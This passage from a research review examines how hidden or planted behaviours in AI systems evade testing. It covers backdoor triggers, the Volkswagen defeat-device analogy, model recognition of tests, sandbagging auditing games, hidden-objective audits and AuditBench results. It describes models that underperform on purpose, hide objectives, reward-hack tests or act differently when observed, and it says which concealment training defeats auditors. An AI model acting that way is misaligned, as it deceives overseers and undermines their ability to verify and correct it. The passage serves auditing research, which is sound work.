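which comes to at least 7εL/32 when mε is no more than 1/8.

This bound contains ε where the passive bound contains δ, so it is much weaker. Randomly spread triggers appear at the same average rate in every collection of inputs, including those from real use. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction alone cannot make triggers far more common in use than in tests. With ε at one in a million, L at 0.96 and 10,000 questions, the guaranteed error is only about 0.00002 percentage points.

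Srivastava relies on a cryptographic assumption to show that the gap between testing and use can be large even when the tester is adaptive. The argument assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, and that the tester has neither the secret nor a way to compute the function. The trigger can then be present in every real use, yet no efficient tester can tell the system from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers rely on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

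The work is a single-author preprint. In one later proof, about testers who can inspect the model, Srivastava corrects the theorem's constant partway through. The proof of the passive bound uses a standard statistical technique and is short enough to check by hand. All the bounds describe worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such conditions.

### Near matches

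Learned triggers are often less exact than stated in the first premise. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in models, then tested them with random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each length, and measured how often the behaviour appeared. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded often, especially to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less. The researchers saw no clear relation between model size and the response to partial triggers.

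For the Gemma model, a vertical bar alone could activate the behaviour. Vertical bars occur in ordinary tables and code, so a tester might have activated it by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could activate planted behaviours, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

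A test that uses only part of a backdoor's trigger can miss the backdoor. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the full three-word trigger worked on 99.23 per cent of inputs in one data set, but a single word from it worked on only 20.94 per cent. Keeping more words of a longer trigger could raise the rate.

If near matches make triggering inputs 100 times more common in the tests, the tester needs about 30,000 tests instead of the 3 million that the exact trigger would require. But the researchers in these experiments made near matches by altering a trigger they already knew. A tester who doesn't know the trigger must first find a near match, which can be hard. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour connected with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced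 without a prompt was related to the behaviour, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft notes that near matches also shorten its own scanner's search, but the scanner needs the model's files, which a tester with black-box access does not have.

### Creating rare conditions on purpose

Tests that measure overall quality well tend to include few of the rare inputs that could trigger a hidden component. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a single failure does not show that an AI system is defective, because researchers can probably always find some input that fools it. It argues that only statistics over many cases can show this, so the test set should contain inputs in proportion to their frequency in use. Such a set gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but a condition that occurs once in a million cases in use will appear only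 about once in a million test cases.

An auditor looking for dormant components therefore needs a separate set of tests in which unusual conditions are far more common than in real use. These tests can show that such a component is present, but they can't estimate the error rate the public would encounter.

Leftover code is a good target for such tests because its triggers are usually ordinary, such as a date, an error state, or an account type that few customers have. Programmers write conditions to deal with real circumstances, and the conditions stay in the code when those circumstances change. This claim is inferred from how people write software, not from measured frequencies, but examples are easy to find. The defensive code that Keaton describes is triggered by a hardware failure, and Anthropic's fallback models are triggered by an overload.

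A branch of code that runs only on 29 February is active on one day in 1,461, but a tester can reach it at the first attempt by setting the clock of a test copy to that date. The tester can also disconnect the database, open an account of a rare type, or send enough traffic that the system switches to an older model. These tests require control over a copy of the system, which someone who can only type questions into the public version does not have.

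Conditions can also combine, which multiplies the cases to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and a program may well be able to run them all, but thirty make more than a billion. Software testers use combinatorial testing to choose a smaller set of combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* rejects that technique as a basis for judging the quality of an AI system, because its results don't reflect how often inputs occur in use. This objection concerns error rates, so it doesn't rule out using the technique to find old code.

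These methods fail if the component acts only when there are no signs of a test. ε is then zero in every test that contains such a sign, however unusual the other conditions are.

### More tests, and better ones

A provider that reports 10,000 tests may have made far fewer independent attempts to find a hidden component. Test writers often begin with templates, so the total may consist of 100 questions, each with 100 sets of names and incomes. If the component's trigger depends on a question's phrasing, those tests amount to only about 100 attempts to find it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that all the inputs in a test may have been "easy" for the software. An assessor who cannot rule this out may gain little confidence from further clean results, and needs other evidence, such as how the testers chose the inputs. *The Unnecessity of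 Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to calculate a cautious level of confidence when independence is in doubt.

For some components, the number of tests is not much of an obstacle. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* notes that testers can occasionally try every possible input, and suggests that many programs embedded in devices are small enough to run millions of tests easily. The benefits office's eligibility scripts could be tested this way. A script that takes only a household size from 1 to 10 and one of 100,000 whole-euro incomes has a million possible inputs. Nobody can try every input to the assistant as a whole, because residents can phrase a question in practically unlimited ways.

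Live traffic supplies far more inputs than tests do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a trigger present in one in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times daily, while a test set of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1 per cent chance of containing it. Real users also write things that no test author thought of. However, live traffic reveals a hidden component only after users have received wrong answers, and only if somebody notices the errors.

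Jones and colleagues tried to obtain part of this information before release. A query may have a small probability of producing a harmful answer even if every answer the tester has seen was harmless. They estimated this probability for each query in a small set, measured how the highest values grew as the number of queries increased, and extended the trend to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

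The method has several limits when used to find hidden components. The forecast depends on the ten highest values, so the choice of test queries can change it considerably. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and requires the tester to specify the bad behaviour in advance. A component that has no effect on the output until its exact trigger appears would produce no rising probabilities to extrapolate from.

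### Following up a suspicion

The figure of 3 million tests applies to a tester who has no lead on what triggers the behaviour. If a complaint mentions a resident's employer, the auditor can test employer names directly. With 2,000 employers in the county, the auditor can take one eligible case and ask about it once without an employer, then once with each name. Using this form of metamorphic testing, the auditor will find the behaviour within 2,001 queries if an employer's name reliably triggers it.

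Besides complaints, an auditor may find clues in an old manual that mentions a discontinued scheme, a change record for a script that was replaced but not deleted, or a former engineer's memory of a workaround. Even a vague suspicion narrows the search if it limits the kinds of input to try, but it helps less as the number of possibilities grows. If the behaviour requires a particular combination of one of 2,000 employers and one of 50 postcodes, there are 100,000 combinations. Only experiments can show how often auditors succeed in such searches when they start with little information.

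### Accident and concealment

Testing under rare conditions works best for finding legacy components that were left in by accident, because nobody chose their triggers to avoid a test and the triggers usually come from the business that the software serves. Live traffic helps for the same reason. Customers with a rare account type, for example, will eventually use the system, and their bad results can build up in the records. Staff memories and old documents can also point to these components.

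Testing inputs that nearly match a trigger gives little help with old code, because a condition in code is normally exact, so a branch for 29 February does not run on 28 February. Near matches do help find behaviours that a model has learned, whether by accident or because somebody planted them. This gives testers one of their few advantages over someone deliberately hiding a behaviour, who may not fully control how wide a range of inputs triggers it. Testers cannot count on this advantage, because models differ in how they respond to near matches, and Srivastava's worst-case triggers have no useful near matches.

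The other methods are weaker when someone is deliberately hiding a component. That person has no reason to choose a trigger that testers routinely create, so a list of ordinary business conditions is unlikely to include it. Live traffic may not contain the trigger until the person decides to use it, and the provider may then see only a single odd event. A suspicion from outside the system, for example from a whistleblower or an earlier incident, still helps.

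Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently. Their proof covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when testers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For auditors who can also read the weights and training data, the paper proves this only for two simple families, random Fourier feature models and certain networks with one hidden layer.

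The black-box result applies directly to a program that approves or rejects loan applications, because such a program is a classifier. The result does not formally cover a chatbot that writes free text. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for the work's mathematical rigour. The proofs show that such backdoors are possible but do not estimate how many deployed systems contain one.

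In another single-author preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who plants a behaviour only through the labels of training examples cannot protect it in this way. If a model can learn the behaviour from those labels, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn its trigger condition too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the argument. But the defender must already have examples of inputs that do and do not activate the behaviour, which an auditor who has never seen the behaviour occur does not have.

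## Systems that behave differently when they are being tested

A system's behaviour is test-dependent if it changes when signs of a test are present. Suppose the benefits assistant's provider runs all its tests from a staff account, and a routing rule sends staff accounts to the newest model and residents to an older one. With enough tests, the provider would eventually hit a rare trigger, but no number of tests from the staff account would reveal anything about the residents' model, because none would reach it.

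Test and live set-ups often differ for ordinary reasons, as in this example, where nobody meant to deceive anyone. The results still mislead an assessor. The best-documented case of deliberate deception comes from the car industry.

### The Volkswagen case

Before a manufacturer can sell a diesel car in the United States, the car has to pass an emissions test on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the main American profile, which lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and imitates a city route with frequent stops. Regulators publish the profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, which also lets every manufacturer know exactly what a test looks like.

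According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The certification results accurately showed that the cars met the limits in the laboratory.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-governmental International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the on-road emissions of Volkswagen diesels. Road driving does not follow the official test's driving profile, so the measurements covered conditions that the laboratory test excluded. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were high in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment, which makes a single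 faulty part an unlikely explanation.

The road measurements revealed a gap but not its cause. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), says that Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015, after the EPA and CARB had investigated further and demanded an explanation. The affected cars went back to model year 2009.

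### What the engine code contained

Contag and colleagues examined the firmware of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. Volkswagen's version compared the distance driven over time with limits set around official test profiles, and it treated every trip as a test until the driving ruled that out. Such a check can be crude, because if it mistakes an ordinary trip for a test, the car only runs cleanly for a while. General Motors used a much simpler check in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so the software treated air conditioning as a sign of ordinary driving.

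The researchers then wrote CurveDiff, a program that searches a firmware image (a copy of the control unit's software) for code that compares driving with a profile. It reads the code without running it. They tried it on 963 images and completed the analysis for 924, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 926. CurveDiff flagged 406 images, or 44 per cent, and typically took less than two minutes per image.

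In 333 of the flagged images, at least one profile check was active. The other 73 contained the checking code, but it was deactivated because no profile was active. In at least 268 images, the check could change how the engine recirculates exhaust gas, which affects nitrogen oxide emissions. The stored settings showed that it did so in 247 of those.

The 44 per cent figure does not generalise to all diesel cars, because the images came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from car-tuning enthusiasts. CurveDiff also detects only one design of defeat device and does not look for timers, such as the one Contag and colleagues found by hand in a Fiat 500X. That function cleaned the exhaust catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels had a mechanism for detecting laboratory tests,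 and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

### The duty to declare conditional functions

American certification rules define an auxiliary emission control device as any element of a car's design, including software, that senses a condition such as temperature or speed and changes how the emission controls work. A manufacturer must list every such device in its application for certification and justify each one that makes the controls less effective. A device that does so may be lawful if, for example, it protects the engine from damage or helps it start. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a defeat device, and the regulator cannot certify a car that has one.

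The list makes a violation easier to prove. To prove that a function is a defeat device, the regulator has to establish what it does on the road and rebut the manufacturer's reasons for it, whereas proving that it is undeclared only requires finding it and checking that it is missing from the application. A function that would have been lawful if declared can therefore be a breach if the manufacturer leaves it out, whatever its purpose.

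The rule did not expose Volkswagen, because a company that cheats on the test can also leave the device off the list. The rule becomes useful once somebody has read the code or obtained an odd measurement. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act does not expressly require a list of the conditions under which a system's behaviour changes.

### Planted detectors, learned recognition and underperformance

Someone can build a test detector into an AI system, as Volkswagen did with its cars, by writing it into the code or training the model. A model can also learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, since exam questions and staged scenarios rarely look like real requests. This recognition compromises a test only if it affects the model's output. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the ability to recognise a test from the propensity to act on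 that recognition. They note that a model might behave better in a test, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Sandbagging usually means that a model performs worse on a test than it can. It worries evaluators most when they test for dangerous abilities, because a poor score makes the model look safe. It may result from a planted condition or a learned one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers could cause it by mistake, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow method that only hides it.

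### How often models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 conversations that the model had produced in tests and in real use, and asked it which were which. They also used automated monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

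| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The written reasoning says that this is a test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| The written reasoning considers grading or oversight | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The first row covers ordinary tests of skill and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving users or cheating on a task. A system that behaved well only when it classified a conversation as a test could pass nearly every test in this row and still behave badly in about 95 per cent of real conversations. The study gives no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this, but tests like these could not rule it out.

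Li and colleagues compared 12 models from several developers. They showed each model 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A model's score is the chance that its answers rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

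The scores depend partly on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and the choice of questions could lower a score by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the replies in a real transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings. Both studies asked models directly, which assumes that they answer honestly and measures what they can do when prompted, not how often the distinction affects their work unprompted.

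White-box methods examine a model's internal activity, so they do not rely on asking the model whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Counted by turns of the conversation, 6.5 per cent had such signs only in the internal activity, 0.8 per cent only in the text, and 0.3 per cent in both. A further 9.4 per cent were unclear. Someone who read only the text would have found signs in 1.1 per cent of turns, compared with 7.6 per cent using both methods.

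Anthropic still describes the rates as "significant, and not always verbalized" in its June 2026 card for the later Mythos 5. It also reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

So far, the measured effects on behaviour are much smaller than the rates at which models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only 5 of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1 per cent. This gap is the difference in how readily a model goes along with requests when it appears to be observed and when it does not. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated suspicion of a test had little effect on what it did. Anthropic similarly described the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 as modest, but considered the trend worth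 watching.

Anthropic tested the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and running its behavioural tests again. According to results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, some bad behaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and other results changed little.

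Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than it was in the tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution with real users. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which is right. He also notes that the suppression reduced stated suspicion more reliably than unstated suspicion, so the experiment may have left part of the effect in place.

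None of these studies examines a model deliberately built to cheat. A detector planted to recognize tests could change a model's behavior as much as its maker wanted, so the modest effects found in ordinary models are no reassurance about deliberate cheating.

### An auditing game on underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, worked with FAR.AI and Anthropic to find out whether auditors could identify deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues set up a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify the underperforming ones. Two of the five underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to attract suspicion.

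The blue team had the models' weights, their test results and a weaker model that it knew was benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct examples from a stronger model. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was an underperformer.

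| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on computer-security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a padded copy of the trusted weak model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. It flagged all three benign models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. Yew was the trusted weak model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its mistakes suspicious because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better. In the second phase, the team got two right and still flagged two of the three benign models. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities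 because the rules for winning required high confidence.

Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, a model the red team had trained to make the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weaker one. Changing the prompt to draw out better performance often raised the benign models' scores as much as the underperformers'. Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, consistently gave Cedar high deception scores. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team did not trust the results enough to act on them.

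Training on a single correct example worked best. It fully restored Cedar's performance. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak during the game, but in a later check it raised Oak's score on the security exercises by about 35 percentage points. It also raised Baobab's score on one set of science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not underperforming on purpose. Improvement after training therefore did not prove that a model had been holding back, which made the method better for removing underperformance than for detecting it.

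The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game with simpler models. It caught one of the two underperformers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. Its methods worked reasonably well until the red team made a serious effort to defeat them. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a general false alarm rate. The red team also used training to make models underperform directly, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might be easier or harder to catch.

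### Unannounced and realistic tests

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory testing (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). An AI auditor can do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account and asking questions at unpredictable times. This works against any rule that depends on the account, the network address or the date of an inspection, and would expose the staff-account rule in the benefits example.

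A model can recognise a surprise inspection as a test if it uses a standard question set. Williams and colleagues found that the GPT-5.2 detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. Some suspicious-looking questions are harmless, however. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users make the same odd request, a model will probably react to it the same way in use, so the test remains representative. This reasoning does not apply to an artificial environment, which the model would not encounter in use.

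### Replaying real traffic

Tests can be made much more realistic by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier version of ChatGPT, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. All three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. An automated audit of the new replies would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

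The forecasts of how often faults would occur were rougher. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but the method predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. On average across 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, though they were more accurate where rates changed substantially.

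A replay of limited size can still miss rare conditions, and the provider normally holds the traffic. An outside auditor can use public collections of conversations instead, but these gave results that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. To find hidden components, the auditor would have to replay the traffic through the whole product, because replaying it through the main model alone bypasses the router and any reserve model.

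### Measuring in use and comparing internal activity

Measurement in use exposed Volkswagen, and it is the hardest remedy to evade because the system has to behave normally for ordinary users. For the benefits assistant, an auditor could draw a random sample of residents' questions, work out the right answers by hand, and compare them with the assistant's answers. The auditor would need access to the conversations, or volunteers willing to share theirs.

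An auditor needs the model's weights to compare its internal activity in tests and in real use. A consistent difference would be a warning that the tests are unrepresentative, even if the answers look identical. It would not establish that behaviour changes, so Anthropic also suppressed the signal and looked for an effect. The blue team's experience with probes suggests that auditors should validate such a signal on benign models that behave oddly before an audit begins. The comparison also covers only the model, so it would miss the staff-account rule.

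### Where the comparison with cars holds and fails

The Volkswagen case applies to AI when a provider writes code or settings that make a system behave differently under test. The test is predictable, the provider gains from passing it, and an outsider can expose the difference by measuring the system in ordinary use. Reading the code can then show why the behavior differs. Requiring providers to declare conditional functions in such components would also make sense.

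The approach used for vehicle emissions fits learned behaviour less well. Contag and colleagues could search for a recognisable pattern of instructions, but a model's weights contain no such instructions. A provider also cannot declare a condition that nobody knows the model has learned. Nitrogen oxide emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, whereas judging an assistant's answer usually takes a person or another model, and either can be wrong.

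AI auditors can imitate real use more closely than car emissions testers can. A text model receives only text, so a well-made replay can give it almost the same input as real use, whereas a car on a dynamometer is physically different from a car on a road. But auditors can also lose access to the system they want to examine, because a provider can replace a hosted model overnight, after which nobody outside the company can measure the old one. Volkswagen's cars stayed on the road with their software inside, so researchers could examine it years later.

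## How often auditors find planted behaviours by questioning a model

The figure of 3 million tests for a one-in-a-million trigger assumes that the tester draws questions at random. An auditor can search more selectively. She can ask about the model's aims, notice an odd emphasis in one answer and pursue it in the next, or get the model to write text that resembles its training data. Her success depends on her ideas and on how much of the behaviour shows when its trigger is absent. No formula predicts her success rate, so researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and count how often auditors can name it. This task differs from the game on underperformance, where the blue team only had to say which of five models were suspect.

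### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how the researchers trained the model on 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model learned to write answers that would score well if these beliefs were true, and the researchers then trained it to hide this.

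Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams identified the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. That team could question the model but also lacked its weights, so the game does not show how much the weights alone would have helped. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions had a 0 per cent success rate in the same game.

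The data helped because some of it described the false beliefs plainly. Without such a description, a team that saw a strange recipe had to guess why it contained chocolate. An auditor cannot count on finding a description of behaviour that a model picked up by accident, since nobody will have written one.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. All three teams with data succeeded, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate for such teams could be as low as 37 per cent. A human team also cannot replay the game once it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built automated auditors that can play the Marks game many times (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025), which lets researchers measure whether a tool improves the average result.

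### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others appear only when a particular subject comes up. For example, a subtle preference for Russia's interests appears in discussions of foreign policy.

The four models with the same behaviour differ in their training. Two learned it from documents that describe it, and two from example conversations that display it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour. They used a milder method for one model in each pair and a stricter method that also penalised admissions for the other.

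The researchers told the investigator, a small commercial model called Claude Haiku 4.5, that the target had a planted behaviour. The investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens of its own before narrowing its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged that any guess captured the planted behaviour. The researchers made 16 runs on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

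| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a special prompting technique, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation and many varied fragments of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation and many varied contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many varied prompts with a fixed opening for the target's reply | 51.6% |
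| Conversation and summaries from Petri, a general automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation and an adjustment of internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write 20 or 100 prompts at a time. The same techniques didn't help when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. The investigator often didn't try them, and it never used raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

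Identification rates differed widely between behaviours. One behaviour makes the target withhold information when a user might harm animals, and the investigator identified it through plain conversation in 60 of 64 runs. Another, similar to the employer behaviour in the benefits assistant, makes the target give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this one through plain conversation. When it had the target write users' messages in bulk, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff of different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the example-trained one, both with the milder concealment training.

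### Why the training method mattered

The average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3 per cent, for document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and lowest, at 22.2 per cent, for example-trained models with the stricter concealment training. On the latter models, 9 of 12 added tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Raw-text completion, the best tool overall, succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models, probably because continuing a document is close to what they were trained to do.

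Tools that read or adjust internal activity followed a similar pattern. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On example-trained models with the milder concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stricter training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 percentage points on example-trained ones.

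The difference seems to come partly from what each kind of training leaves in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple tools could identify, from a model's internal activity, the subject of the documents it was trained on. Document-trained models also readily described their behaviour before the concealment training, whereas most example-trained models did not. A model that can describe its behaviour is more likely to show related activity when an auditor asks about its goals, and three of the five tools read activity only on 50 general questions of this kind. A behaviour that appears only when a particular subject comes up may produce no related activity on such questions. This last point is an inference from the study's design, and the study did not test it separately.

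The investigator also misused good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test results. A tool that sorts internal activity into recognisable topics pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The honesty adjustment hurt the investigation because it often made targets admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. When the investigator used such evidence well, the gain could be large. On one document-trained model that was biased against AI regulation, it succeeded in one of 16 runs with plain conversation and in eight with the topic-sorting tool. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two bulk prompting tools, which need no access to the weights.

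### A fault that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a model scan 11,060 transcripts of the investigations for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth of them, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stricter concealment training. The researchers traced the fault to the training data, where an average of 11.2 per cent of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so the figures above come from the corrected models.

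This is a rare example of auditors finding an accidental fault, and the fault was common and easy for anyone reading the transcripts to recognise. The scan also flagged other oddities, but when the researchers tried to reproduce them in about 17,000 new samples, they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that these oddities arose by chance from random variation in wording. An auditor of a deployed system would also find it difficult to tell a chance result from a hidden component with a very rare trigger, because neither would reappear reliably.

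### Questioning a copy of the model

An auditor can also train a second model on the first one's answers and question the copy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried this on the 14 AuditBench models that had received both document training and the milder concealment training. To make each copy, they trained the ordinary Llama model on a suspect model's answers to everyday chat questions. Under the most direct of three prompts, the suspect models described their planted behaviour in 22 per cent of answers on average, and the copies did so in 65 per cent at the stage of training when they disclosed it most often. The copies seem to have learned the behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it.

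To check whether the copying created false admissions, Prasanna and colleagues repeated it with a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5 per cent of the answers matched. For the other two, which concern emotional attachment and self-promotion, 16.5 per cent matched, mostly because models pressed to name a secret goal tend to invent one of that kind.

The gains were much smaller when the copy started from a different, smaller model or when the suspect model had undergone the stricter concealment training. The method also needs more than black-box access, because Prasanna and colleagues trained the copies on the probabilities of possible next words. A provider could supply these probabilities and the original model to start from.

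### What auditors reported about clean models

Every one of AuditBench's 56 target models has a planted behaviour, so there is no false alarm rate to set beside its success rates. The investigator's instructions ruled out the possibility that a model was normal. It could also make nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty.

A clean model can mislead an auditor by producing answers that describe secret goals it does not have. In the experiments by Prasanna and colleagues, 9 per cent of answers from the ordinary Llama model, before any copying, matched the emotional-attachment behaviour under the most direct prompt, and 6.5 per cent matched the self-promotion behaviour. Because these figures count single answers, they do not give the false alarm rate for an auditor who weighs many answers together.

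A few small trials with human auditors have included clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and did not flag two benign ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they did. The practice round of Taylor and colleagues' underperformance game also produced no false alarms. Its three clean models were unmodified and had no odd habits that might attract suspicion. Finding no false alarms on five clean models across both trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the final round of the underperformance game, the blue team initially flagged every benign model.

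### Searching for a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician. The behaviour was meant to appear only when a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit. It appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

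The auditors used five ways of questioning the models, including direct questions, fixed openings for the reply, and raw text to continue. They wrote ten prompts for each, adapted them to what the auditor was assumed to know, and collected three answers to each prompt. The table gives the results for the three models, with 150 answers from each model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
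|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
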